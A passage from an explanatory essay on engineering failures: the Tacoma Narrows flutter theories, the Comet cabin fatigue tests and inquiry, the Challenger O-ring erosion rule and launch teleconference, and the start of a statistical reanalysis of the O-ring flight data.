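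The explanations also differ on what sets the rhythm of the forces on the deck. In resonance, the rhythm comes from an outside force, and the response weakens as the wind speed moves away from the matching value. In flutter, it comes from the deck's own motion, which is why Billah and Scanlan called the twisting self-excited. A faster wind makes flutter worse.

Resonance probably does explain the earlier bouncing. Song and colleagues simulated the air and the bridge together, starting with a motionless deck in a steady wind. Vortex shedding first locked on to a vertical vibration, whose frequency and wavelength agreed well with the records of 1940. After that vibration levelled off, a twist appeared and grew exponentially, again at the recorded frequency. To keep the computation manageable, they made the air much more viscous than it really is. They also left out structural damping, but this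 probably matters little, since Scanlan found in 1976 that the exact amount of mechanical damping has little effect on flutter.

Why the twisting started so suddenly is still disputed. If the threshold was near 21 miles per hour, the bridge must have survived stronger winds before. A clamp holding the mid-span ties to the north cable slipped, and the 1941 board thought this probably let the twisting begin. Arioli and Gazzola have argued instead that the cause is the structure itself. In their equations, which include no wind, a vertical oscillation above a certain energy abruptly becomes a twisting one. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) quotes the mathematician McKenna's view that there is no consensus on what caused the change.

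A purely structural model cannot explain what set the deck moving or what kept adding energy to the twisting for an hour, so the final stage seems to require some form of flutter. The design lesson is much the same whatever the trigger was because, as STRUCTURE magazine notes, every theory attributes the collapse partly to the long, narrow, shallow and light deck.

### The rule that failed

Melan derived deflection theory from mechanics, so it is not an empirical rule, and the board's finding on static forces supports it. The error was in the design practice that developed around the theory. Engineers checked large suspension bridges for weight, traffic and steady wind, but not for whether the wind could make them oscillate. This practice served as a design rule because it determined which designs passed. The main evidence for it was that large suspension bridges had stood for about half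 a century without a check for oscillation.

Those bridges had deep trusses, great weight or both. The George Washington Bridge, which the reviewers cited as a precedent for shallow stiffening, had a roadway more than five times as heavy per foot as Tacoma's. Large size and resistance to wind had always come together, so engineers could not tell from the record which of them kept the bridges still. The threshold formula suggests it was the resistance, because the relevant dimensionless group, U/(f × B), does not include length, though length can affect the frequency. A narrow deck that twists slowly has a high value at any given wind speed, however long it is.

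The practice was an empirical rule, but relevant theory was available. According to Scanlan's 2002 history, flutter had troubled aircraft in the First World War, and by the late 1930s aerodynamicists had a firm mathematical account of it for thin wings. That account would have given bridge engineers a reason to test their designs. They could not have used it to calculate a safe wind speed, because figures for wings are wrong for blunt bridge decks, as Scanlan later showed.

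Bridges that stayed up also had less margin than their record suggested. Scanlan describes wind-tunnel tests in the 1950s that found strong torsional instability in model sections of both the original Golden Gate deck and Tacoma's. Engineers added bracing to the Golden Gate around 1955, but in 2002 he still rated its stability as only marginally acceptable. The replacement bridge at Tacoma, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep and grates in the roadway to let the wind through. Engineers now routinely test model sections of long-span bridges in wind tunnels.

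### Whether engineers had forgotten the earlier failures

Petroski attributes the collapse to a selective use of history. *The Design Climate for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2012), a chapter he first published in 1994, argues that designers extrapolated from bridges that had stood, and that some "forgot or ignored" the wind failures that had shaped those bridges. His essay *Design as Obviating Failure* goes further, accusing the engineers of the 1930s of not knowing the history of failures. Roebling had described several such failures in an 1841 paper, before he built his great bridges.

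The gap in time lends this some support. Fuller and Zollman's *Galloping Gertie* notes that nearly 50 years had passed since the previous collapse of this kind, longer than most engineering careers.

But the information was easy to find. STRUCTURE magazine names two nineteenth-century bridges destroyed by wind, Charles Ellet's at Wheeling and Edward Serrell's between Lewiston and Queenston, and says that the literature of the day documented such failures well. James Kip Finch published a history of them in Engineering News Record (1941) four months after the collapse. The board's wording suggests that engineers knew of the old failures but thought them irrelevant to a bridge this large. That fits engineers ignoring the failures better than forgetting them, though the board was writing after the collapse, and one of its members had reason to judge his profession leniently.

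Teaching the history might have prevented the collapse if the engineers had never heard of the Wheeling bridge. Engineers who knew of it but thought their own bridge was too big to behave the same way would have needed evidence about size, such as a test of a model deck before construction.

Ammann was more forgiving. He wrote that structures which enter "new fields of magnitude" raise problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide, and that engineers must accept some failures in order to make progress. This is hard to accept in full because the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which was partly his own design, was already moving in the wind more than a year before the Tacoma bridge fell.

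## The Comet, where a strength test stood in for a fatigue test

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge never checked whether the wind could make it oscillate. De Havilland, which made the first jet airliner to carry passengers, the Comet, was more cautious. It tested the cabin to higher pressures than any regulation required, yet two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, after fewer than 1,300 pressurised flights each. Investigators blamed fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. De Havilland had relied mainly on a strength test to rule out fatigue.

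### A cabin for 35,000 feet

Lord Cohen led the public inquiry, advised by three technical assessors. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains that, to carry a profitable load with jet engines, the Comet had to be very light and to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The working difference between cabin and outside pressure, P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50% more than in general use.

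Each flight pressurised the cabin once and then released the pressure. British and international rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its working pressure, P, without permanent deformation and 2P without breaking. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested to 2P, partly to guard against a window or door blowing out. It also relied on the design rule that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail by fatigue in service at P. The Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness requirements, and other experts believed this too.

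The rule made some sense, because metal lasts longer under repeated loading if each load is small compared with its strength. A stronger cabin should therefore last longer, but the rule doesn't predict how long. A strength test shows only that a cabin can bear a few loadings, and de Havilland wanted the Comet to make about 10,000 pressurised flights. The number of loadings is therefore a regime variable. A new cabin is limited by the pressure that would burst it, but after enough flights it is limited by fatigue.

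Engineers already knew that wings could fail from fatigue. Gusts had broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wing under repeated loads with the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's research centre at Farnborough. Until about the middle of 1952, nobody realised that cabins might need the same kind of test.

### Stress at the window corners

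The tension in a cabin's skin cannot cross a window opening, so it is higher around the edges and highest at the corners. Engineers call this a stress concentration. De Havilland calculated that the stress near the window corners at pressure P averaged 28,000 psi over two or three inches of skin, less than half the roughly 65,000 psi that would break the alloy. After the accidents, the RAE's measurements indicated a stress of about 43,000 psi at the very edge.

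De Havilland doubted the higher figure because it implied a stress of 86,000 psi at 2P, about 30% more than the metal could bear, yet the test cabin had survived 2P. The court's assessors explained that the metal at the corner had yielded, stretching slightly and permanently, and the surrounding metal had taken up the load. A cabin with a small overstressed spot in its skin can therefore pass a strength test, even though that spot is enough to start a fatigue crack.

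### The tests before the accidents

De Havilland did its main pressure tests on two cabin sections. It loaded the front section, which was 26 feet long, about 30 times to between P and 2P, and another 2,000 times to slightly over P. (Elsewhere Cohen counts only about 20 overloads, two of them at 2P.) These tests were meant to show that the cabin was sound as a pressure vessel, not to measure its resistance to fatigue.

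Regulators then began to worry about fatigue in cabins. In June 1953, when no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights, the Air Registration Board proposed a test of 15,000 loadings. *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, a lecture by the University of Birmingham metallurgist Withey (2019), gives the proposed pressure as 1¼P. In July de Havilland loaded the same front section to P about 16,000 times, until the skin failed by fatigue at the corner of a window.

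Cohen puts the total at 18,000 loadings by September. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* gives 16,000, probably because it leaves out the 2,000 earlier loadings. Withey assigns the two figures to different sections of cabin, but Cohen describes a single specimen. Both figures are well above 10,000, and de Havilland concluded that the cabin was safe with an ample margin.

### Elba and Naples

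The first Comet to break up in flight came down in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court attributed the loss to severe gusts or to how the pilot handled the aircraft in the storm. Cohen saw no sufficient reason to doubt this, and the FAA notes that the storm is still the official cause.

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba in good weather, killing 35. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for the cause. The committee considered fatigue, but chiefly in the wing. De Havilland had earlier relied on its test of 18,000 loadings to keep the Comet flying. Its designers now thought the same test had removed any doubt about the cabin, so they ruled out cabin fatigue, which was the real cause. After many modifications, mostly to parts other than the cabin, flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen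 days later G-ALYY broke up near Naples, killing 21.

The RAE next put a whole Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped up its cabin while bending its wings as gusts would. The test used water because a burst with air would have been like the explosion of a 500-pound bomb. G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, the cabin burst, starting at the corner of an escape hatch.

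An Italian fishing boat later brought up a piece of G-ALYP's roof that showed signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of a window that housed a radio aerial. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that neither failure began at a passenger window, although people often blame the Comet's square windows. Nobody found where the Naples failure began, because most of that wreck lay too deep to recover. Cohen attributed it to fatigue because the circumstances were similar.

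### Why the test section lasted so long

The RAE later tested another Comet, G-ALYR, under pressure alone. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962) report in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* that the first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles. They repaired it at 6,042 cycles, when it was about to cause a catastrophic failure.

| Cabin | Loading | Pressure cycles at first failure |
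|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | Overloads up to 2P, then pressure only | About 18,000 |
| G-ALYR | 747 flights, then pressure only | About 6,000 (failure imminent) |
| G-ALYU | 1,230 flights, then pressure and wing loads | 3,060 |
| G-ALYP (Elba) | Service | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY (Naples) | Service | 900 |

The earlier overloading may explain the front section's long life. When the pressure came off after a loading to 2P, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal at the corners. That metal then started each later cycle in compression, which would have slowed cracking because cracks grow mainly under tension.

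A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Atkinson and colleagues give a minimum yield strength for the alloy of 20 tons per square inch, about 45,000 psi. Suppose that the metal at the corner yields at exactly that stress, and that the stress would otherwise be 43,000 psi at P:

| Highest pressure applied before | Corner stress with no pressure (psi) | Corner stress at P (psi) |
|---|---|---|
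| P | 0 | 43,000 |
| 1⅓P | −12,000 | 31,000 |
| 2P | −41,000 | 2,000 |

A minus sign means compression. After one loading to 2P, the corner would hardly be in tension during a normal flight. The real effect was probably smaller, because the alloy does not yield at a single fixed stress, but the loading clearly reduced the tension. No Comet in service had been tested to 2P, so the front section no longer represented the aircraft that passengers flew in.

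The section also differed from a real cabin in having fewer windows and a stiff bulkhead across its open end, fairly close to the critical windows. The assessors could not say whether the bulkhead made the section stronger or weaker. The tests left out vibration and the loads of gusts, take-off and landing. Cracks in G-ALYU, which was tested with wing loads, grew about four times as fast as those in G-ALYR. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that the usual simplifications in such tests are likely to make a structure's life look longer than it would be in service.

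Fatigue life also varies widely between nominally identical structures. The court heard that when stresses are high, the longest-lived cabin of a design may survive at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived. The front section lasted only about three times as long as G-ALYR, so chance alone could explain the difference. The FAA attributes the section's long life "in large part" to the overloading. Cohen was more cautious, calling the overloading at least a partial explanation but saying there could be no direct proof of it. The later result from G-ALYR supports his caution.

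Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it unlikely that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical life was 3,000. The RAE replied that lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights span a range of just over three to one, which is normal for fatigue. Tye could suggest no other cause, and Cohen accepted the RAE's conclusion.

Even so, testing a fresh specimen would probably have given de Havilland a useful warning. G-ALYR and G-ALYU both fell well short of the 10,000 flights the company wanted. Either result would have shown that the cabin had a problem, though not that it would fail as early as 900 flights.

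### A strength test two months before the crash

G-ALYP itself had passed a strength test two months before it broke up. On 11 November 1953, after a repair to the passenger door, engineers pressurised its fuselage to 11 psi, or 1⅓P. G-ALYY passed the same test on 15 February 1954 and crashed in April.

Later work on crack growth helps to explain how this could happen. Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, used methods that did not exist in 1954 to estimate that the crack in G-ALYP started from a defect about 0.1 mm across. In his 2019 lecture he revised this to about 1.5 mm, after examining a replica of the broken surface under an electron microscope. He took the alloy's properties from the RAE's tank tests and used the relation

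growth per flight = A × (S × √(πa))⁵

Here a is the length of the crack, S is the change in stress on each flight, and A is a constant for the alloy. The crack grows very slowly at first and very fast at the end. Withey calculated that it would take 1,272 flights to grow from 1.5 mm to 165 mm, compared with the 1,290 flights that G-ALYP had made.

The agreement is closer than the method can justify. With a starting crack of 0.1 mm, the same formula gives about 74,000 flights. Withey also used a calculated skin stress of 128 megapascals, although the RAE had measured a general level of 69. Using the lower figure would multiply the predicted life by 22. The stress near the aerial window was certainly above the general level, but nobody knows it accurately enough to predict the life to within 2%.

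His main point, that a manufacturing defect shortened G-ALYP's life, has better support. G-ALYR developed cracks at 16 corners of its windows and escape hatches but none at its aerial windows, even after 11,319 cycles. G-ALYP failed at an aerial window after only 1,290 cycles, which suggests that something was wrong with that hole.

The formula also roughly indicates what the November test could have detected. G-ALYP flew another 474 hours after the test, or roughly 170 flights. Counting back from the failure gives a crack about 6 mm long on the day of the test. At 1⅓P, only a crack longer than about 90 mm would have burst the cabin. The test showed that the fuselage was strong enough that day, but gave almost no information about the next few hundred flights.

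Inspection would not have been a reliable safeguard either. Withey notes that a plate hid the growing crack. On G-ALYR, where the RAE had stripped the paint and knew where to look, a typical crack was about a quarter of an inch long when first seen, and by then about 90% of its life was over.

### Blame and the change in the rules

Cohen found that no one's negligence or wrongful act had caused the accident at Elba. He judged that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for the time throughout, and was not to blame for believing that the strength test gave enough assurance against fatigue.

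That seems fair for the original design, because the regulator held the same belief. It is more generous for the 1953 tests, because Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that the earlier overloads might lengthen the specimen's life but had accepted the result because the margin was so large. Cohen thought this reasonable given what people knew at the time.

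But the company had also tested at about P, while the Air Registration Board had newly proposed 1¼P to allow for variation between cabins. If cracks grow with the fifth power of stress, as in Withey's formula, raising the pressure by a quarter makes them grow about three times as fast. The front section might then have lasted about 6,000 cycles instead of 18,000, far short of the proposed 15,000. This estimate is rough, and the proposal was not yet binding, but the estimate suggests that much of the apparent margin came from the choice of test.

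During the inquiry the Board announced that it would require at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The British requirements, as revised in July 1956, called for fatigue tests on "a complete pressure cabin which has not been used previously for strength test work". In *Testing the Comet*, a letter to an engineering magazine, Bent says manufacturers still separate the two kinds of test for this reason. Later airliners also had structures designed to survive a crack for a time.

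## Challenger, O-ring erosion limits and a launch below previous flight temperatures

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters parachuted into the sea after each launch, and from the second flight, in November 1981, crews who took them apart sometimes found burnt rubber seals. Engineers could see this damage, unlike the crack that destroyed the Comet near Elba, which grew behind a plate. They calculated how deep the burns could get, decided that the seals could withstand them, and kept flying. On 28 January 1986 *Challenger* took off in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. A seal in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

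### How the joint sealed

Morton Thiokol built the booster motors in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. It sent each motor to Florida by rail in four steel segments, which crews stacked at the launch site. At each field joint, where two segments met, a tongue on the upper segment (the tang) fitted into a groove on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inch thick, sat in channels around the clevis and pressed against the tang. The second ring was a backup in case the first leaked. Putty filled the space between the segments on the side facing the burning fuel.

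The joint needs gas pressure as well as squeezed O-rings to seal. *The Cause of the Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, explains that gas from the burning fuel has to push on the putty, which compresses the air in front of it and drives the first ring into the gap between the tang and clevis.

Meanwhile the gap widens. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter by Dunar and Waring in *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, attributes this to the joint being thicker and stiffer than the case walls on either side. The walls bulge outwards under pressure and bend the tang and clevis apart, which engineers call joint rotation. Thiokol had expected pressure to close the gap, but a 1977 test with pressurised water showed the opposite. The company's supervisor of structures later recalled an opening of up to 0.052 inch.

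For the joint that failed, the Commission estimated that the gap widened by 0.029 inch at the first ring and 0.017 inch at the second. The gap opens fastest 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition and is fully open by 600. Ideally, the gas seats the first ring within 100 to 200 milliseconds. After that, the metal surface is moving away from the ring, which can keep up only if it springs back quickly or the gas pushes it across. The second ring faces the same difficulty. In December 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting the second ring as a dependable backup, but managers at both organisations still assumed it would usually work.

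Much of their confidence came from the Air Force's Titan III, an older rocket on which Thiokol had based the joint. More than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. But the Titan's insulation fitted so tightly that its single O-ring was often exposed to little of the pressure, whereas the shuttle's rings had to take nearly all of it. The shuttle motor was also wider, ran at a pressure a third higher and had a longer, more flexible tang. The Titan record was therefore weak evidence that a ring could hold back the full pressure across an opening gap. When Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, consulted a seal manufacturer in 1979, its staff told him that the gap was larger than any they had encountered.

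### The erosion rule

On the November 1981 shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before the Challenger accident. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to reach the O-rings, yet nobody raised the erosion at the reviews for the next flight.

More O-ring burns turned up in February 1984. The Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* recounts that Thiokol had by then attributed the burns to blowholes in the putty, which let a narrow jet of gas strike one spot on the ring. Thiokol had calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed at 3,000 psi, about three times the pressure in a burning motor. In its March problem report, Marshall concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". NASA headquarters accepted the same argument at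 the end of the month and approved the next flight.

This design rule was sensible in form because it compared a load with a strength, but the margin was tiny. At the hearings Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, claimed a factor of two and a half. He got that figure by comparing the worst burn in a field joint with another test, in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing. Keel, who questioned him for the Commission, pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on a margin of about 5%.

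| Loss a ring had survived in the laboratory (in) | Erosion compared with it (in) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.090, predicted maximum | 1.06 |
| 0.125 | 0.090, predicted maximum | 1.39 |
| 0.125 | 0.053, worst in a field joint | 2.36 |
| 0.125 | 0.171, nozzle joint, April 1985 | 0.73 |

The 0.171 inch of erosion occurred on flight STS 51-B. When Thiokol opened the joint between the left motor and its nozzle that June, it found that the first ring had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum, or about 60% of its thickness, and had apparently never sealed. The second ring had lost 0.032 inch but held.

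Mulloy explained that 0.090 inch was the maximum only if the first ring sealed. The jet then soon fills the small space in front of the ring and stops, but if the ring doesn't seal, gas keeps flowing past it into the space beyond, a process called blow-by. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Commission that blow-by removes rubber much faster than a jet does. The rule therefore covered only erosion by the jet, on the assumption that blow-by would not occur. Similarly, the strength of 100 for the invented blocks was correct only until they began to fail by cracking instead of crushing.

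Marshall concluded that the leak check on STS 51-B had missed a bad seal because its pressure was too low, and it raised the test pressure. Mulloy also imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every flight that followed. The diagnosis may have been right for that nozzle joint, but it gave little reason to trust the field joints. Two of them had let gas past the first ring in January 1985 after passing the stricter check, and two more did so in October. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, put it to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, he should at least have suspected the similar analysis for the field joints.

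### Feynman's objections

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, criticised another version of the argument. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the burns of January 1985 went only a third of the way to the centre of the ring's cross-section, and in a test a ring failed only when cut to the centre.

Richard Feynman compared the O-rings to a bridge beam designed to carry three times its expected load. If the beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, it has no safety factor left, because it was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to erode either, and the depth of erosion varied between flights and joints for reasons nobody understood. Shallow erosion on one flight therefore did not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next.

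Feynman also examined the model behind the predictions. Its treatment of how much heat the jet delivered rested on reasonable physics. To get from heat to lost rubber, however, engineers had fitted a curve to data on a similar material:

erosion = C × heat^0.58

C is a constant, and the exponent is the one that fitted best. Some data points were twice the curve's value and others were half of it. The strength of the jet depended on holes in the putty, which nobody could predict.

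The 1984 margin was fragile. Under this formula, 10% more heat produces 5.7% more erosion, which raises 0.090 inch to 0.095. If the predicted maximum was as uncertain as the data, by a factor of two, the true figure could have been 0.180 inch. Thiokol called its maximum conservative, so it may have included some allowance for scatter, but the erosion on STS 51-B exceeded it anyway.

Feynman wanted full understanding before anyone trusted such a model. Engineers usually don't meet that standard, since they rely on many formulas with little theory behind them. His case is stronger if it is limited to this formula, which described damage the design did not allow for and had scatter many times larger than the margin officials drew from it.

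### What anyone knew about cold joints

The burns of January 1985 occurred on flight STS 51-C, whose joints were at 53°F, the coldest of any launch up to then. Gas had blackened the grease behind the first ring in two field joints. In response, Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back. Engineers held rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart at roughly the rate the joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

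These results were alarming but hard to apply to flight, because the tests had no gas pushing on the rings. At 75°F a ring needed 2.4 seconds to catch up with a gap that opens fully in 0.6 seconds, yet most joints sealed in flight at about that temperature, so gas pressure must have provided much of the sealing force. The tests showed that cold rubber would contribute less, but not how cold it could get before gas pressure alone could no longer seal the joint.

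The claim that nobody had any experience below 53°F is true only of flights. Thiokol had fired four motors on the ground with colder joints:

| Firing or flight | Joint temperature (°F) | Field joints |
|---|---|---|
| Ground firing, February 1979 | 40 | No damage |
| Ground firing, February 1980 | 45 | No damage |
| Ground firing, January 1978 | 49 | No damage |
| Ground firing, October 1984 | 52 | No damage |
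| STS 51-C, January 1985 | 53 | Erosion and blow-by in two joints |
| *Challenger*, January 1986 | 31 | Failure |

The ground firings were weaker evidence than they seemed that the joint worked at 40°F. Thiokol fired these motors lying on their sides, and engineers crawled inside beforehand to pack extra putty into any holes, which nobody could do to a motor standing on the launch pad. Blowholes in the putty were the accepted cause of erosion, so the ground firings left out the defect that did the damage. They covered the temperature, but the test motors, like de Havilland's overloaded cabin section, differed from what flew.

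The Commission gives more than one temperature for *Challenger*. The air was 36°F, and one table lists the joints at 31°F. A later estimate for the coldest part of the failed joint is 28 ± 5°F. The sunlit side of the same booster was about 50°F.

### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol engineers heard that the temperature at the launch site would fall to around 20°F overnight. The Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs that evening's conference call between participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

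Thiokol took the 53°F limit from the coldest previous flight, not from an analysis of how the joint seals. Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be stiffer and slower, so the first ring might still be moving into place when the second could no longer take over. His evidence was the blackened grease from STS 51-C. Someone on the call objected that the October 1985 flight had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had much more of it, but he could not quantify the danger when NASA asked him to.

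Mulloy asked whether it was logical that the system had to be at 53°F to fly. He said Thiokol was proposing a new launch limit the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He cited two tests in which a full-size ring in a full-size groove had sealed at 30°F with gas pressure rising as fast as it does in a motor. When Ride later asked whether the ring had been in a joint, he said it had not. The coldest test he knew of that combined ring and putty was the ground firing at 40°F.

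Even that limit was in dispute. The motor's specification ran from 40 to 90°F, and Mulloy read this as the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, called this reading asinine. He argued that such a large mass of fuel insulates itself so well that several hours at 100 below zero would cool it by only a few degrees. A motor could therefore meet the specification while the rubber O-rings near its surface were far colder than anyone had tested, which made the fuel's average temperature the wrong variable for judging whether the rings would fail.

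George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled at Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol then left the line for half an hour. During the break, its managers discussed the test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing, and took it as evidence that the joint could tolerate some extra blow-by. Mulloy's testimony indicates that Thiokol had tested damaged rings at ordinary temperatures. The tests showed how much rubber a warm ring could lose and still seal, but Boisjoly worried that a cold ring might not move into position in time, and said the cold might "put us in another regime".

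Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back and recommended launching. Lund later told the Commission that the usual roles had somehow switched. Thiokol was used to proving that a motor was ready to fly, but that night it tried unsuccessfully to prove that the motor would fail.

Thiokol's engineers could not have met the demand to prove that the joints would fail. *Challenger* had six field joints, and as Feynman remarked to Boisjoly at the hearings, five of them did not fail, so a claim that joints fail at 28°F would have been wrong about most of them. Still, Mulloy was right that the evidence for 53°F as a limit was poor. Thiokol could honestly say that nobody knew how the joint would behave at 30°F, and under the normal procedure that would have been enough to stop the launch.

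Cameras recorded puffs of black smoke from the joint less than a second after ignition and a flame at about 58 seconds.

### Tests after the accident

Investigators then built small-scale rigs that reproduced the rise in gas pressure and the opening of the joint together. Whether the ring sealed depended heavily on how tightly the parts fitted beforehand. With a starting gap of 0.020 inch between tang and clevis, the ring sealed in most tests even at 25°F. With 0.010 inch, it sealed in four tests at 25°F but let a little gas past. With 0.004 inch, it did not seal at 25°F and was marginal at 40 and 50°F. It sealed every time without letting gas past only at 55°F and above.

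A tighter fit can keep an O-ring from sealing, because it squashes the ring until it fills its channel, leaving no space for gas to get behind it and push. A warm ring springs back and frees itself as the gap opens, but a cold one stays flat. The gap in the joint that failed averaged about 0.004 inch, narrower than it had been because both segments had flown before and earlier use had slightly enlarged them. Engineers had thought of squeeze mainly as protection, and in August 1985 Thiokol's supervisor of structures design had proposed increasing it with thicker shims and O-rings. Those changes might have helped a warm joint and made a cold one worse, though the tests did not settle this.

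Putty could make the problem worse by delaying the gas pressure on the ring. After ten hours in humid air, one batch delayed it by 530 milliseconds at 75°F. Similar putty at 20°F delayed it by 1.9 seconds, by which time the gap would have been fully open. In rigs set to the temperature and squeeze of several of *Challenger*'s joints, the rings did not seal when the pressure was delayed by 250 to 500 milliseconds.

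Temperature was a regime variable for this joint, but the point at which it became dangerous depended on how tightly the parts fit and when the gas arrived, so 53°F was not a physical threshold. A loosely fitting joint might have worked at temperatures well below 53°F, and a tight one with putty that delayed the gas was marginal at 50°F. The ground-test motors may have survived 40°F because their gaps were wider, or because of the hand-packed putty.

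The Commission warned against taking its test results too literally and saw "considerable uncertainty" in extrapolating some of them to full size. The test rigs had a uniform gap, unlike a real joint, and left out aerodynamic loads and the loads from the struts that attach the booster to the fuel tank. One of those struts, close to the failed part of the joint, increased the opening by 10 to 20%. Adopting 55°F as a new launch limit would have repeated the original mistake, though with better data.

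The Rogers Commission blamed the accident on a design that was too sensitive to many factors, including temperature, dimensions, reuse and joint movement. This is more accurate than the popular explanation that cold rubber alone caused the accident.

### Management failure or normalization of deviance

The Commission faulted managers at NASA and Thiokol for repeatedly raising the amount of damage they would accept. It also faulted managers at Marshall for not telling senior officials about the launch constraint or Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought those officials would almost certainly have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

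Dunar and Waring consider this too simple. They argue that Marshall's managers did not believe there was a hazard to hide. The managers had studied the joint and gave more weight to its successes than to its failures. Thiokol even found reassurance in the 1977 water test. The rings had leaked only towards the end of 20 pressure cycles, so the company took the earlier cycles as proof that the design was sound. Hardy later said that the motor tests had been too few and too mild to give realistic information.

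The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known alternative, the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group meets a result its design did not predict, studies it, finds a reason to accept it, and then judges the next result against that decision instead of the original design. Each step follows the organisation's procedures, so nobody need feel they are breaking a rule.

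Her account fits how the erosion limit changed. In 1981 the design allowed no erosion. By 1984 the accepted maximum was 0.090 inch, and flights continued even after the burn of 0.171 inch. Her account fits some of the people less well, because they never came to see the damage as normal. Ray and his superior at Marshall had warned of "catastrophic failure" in 1978, and in July 1985 Boisjoly wrote that a field joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint and kill a crew.

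Poor communication probably explains why the launch went ahead that morning. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed it. But poor communication doesn't explain why the shuttle was still flying with that joint. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the erosion, along with their conclusion that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that this history alone should have led headquarters to require a fix before the next flight, but the shuttle flew five more times before *Challenger*'s last launch.

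## Statistical reanalyses of the O-ring data

On a call the day before the launch, NASA asked Roger Boisjoly how dangerous the cold was, and he could not give a number. The records of earlier shuttle flights contained more information about the danger than anyone used on the call. Statisticians have since reanalysed these records repeatedly to estimate the risk at 31°F, the temperature they assume for *Challenger*'s joints.

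### Flights with and without damage

Shuttles had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, and crews had recovered the boosters from every flight but one. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* defines thermal distress as erosion, blow-by or excessive heating of an O-ring. Engineers had found it in the field joints on seven of the 23 flights:

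| Joint temperature (°F) | 53 | 57 | 58 | 63 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary rings with distress (of 6) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These seven flights show no trend with temperature. The average temperature was 63.8°F for the nine distressed rings and 63.7°F for the seven flights. Someone who saw only this table would conclude that temperature made no difference.

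The other 16 flights had no distress, and all took place at 66°F or above. So all four flights below 66°F had distress, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with distress is about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 66°F cutoff was chosen after looking at the data, but the trend is hard to dismiss. The seven flights with distress show only how many rings were damaged when there was any damage. Engineers also needed the flights without damage to see how often it occurred at each temperature.

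Many textbooks say that on the night before the launch, NASA and Thiokol considered only the flights with O-ring damage. The best-known reanalysis, a 1989 article by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, says that a plot of these seven flights played an important role in the teleconference (Cherry reprints the article's introduction in *Challenger*). According to Tufte's *Visual and Statistical Thinking* (1997), two members of the Commission's staff drew that plot after the accident to illustrate the poor reasoning. The charts that Thiokol sent gave temperatures for only two earlier flights, so the discussion relied on even less data than the plot shows.

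### Logistic regression

A straight line is a poor model for a probability, because it eventually goes below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by working with the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds changes in a straight line with temperature:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × T

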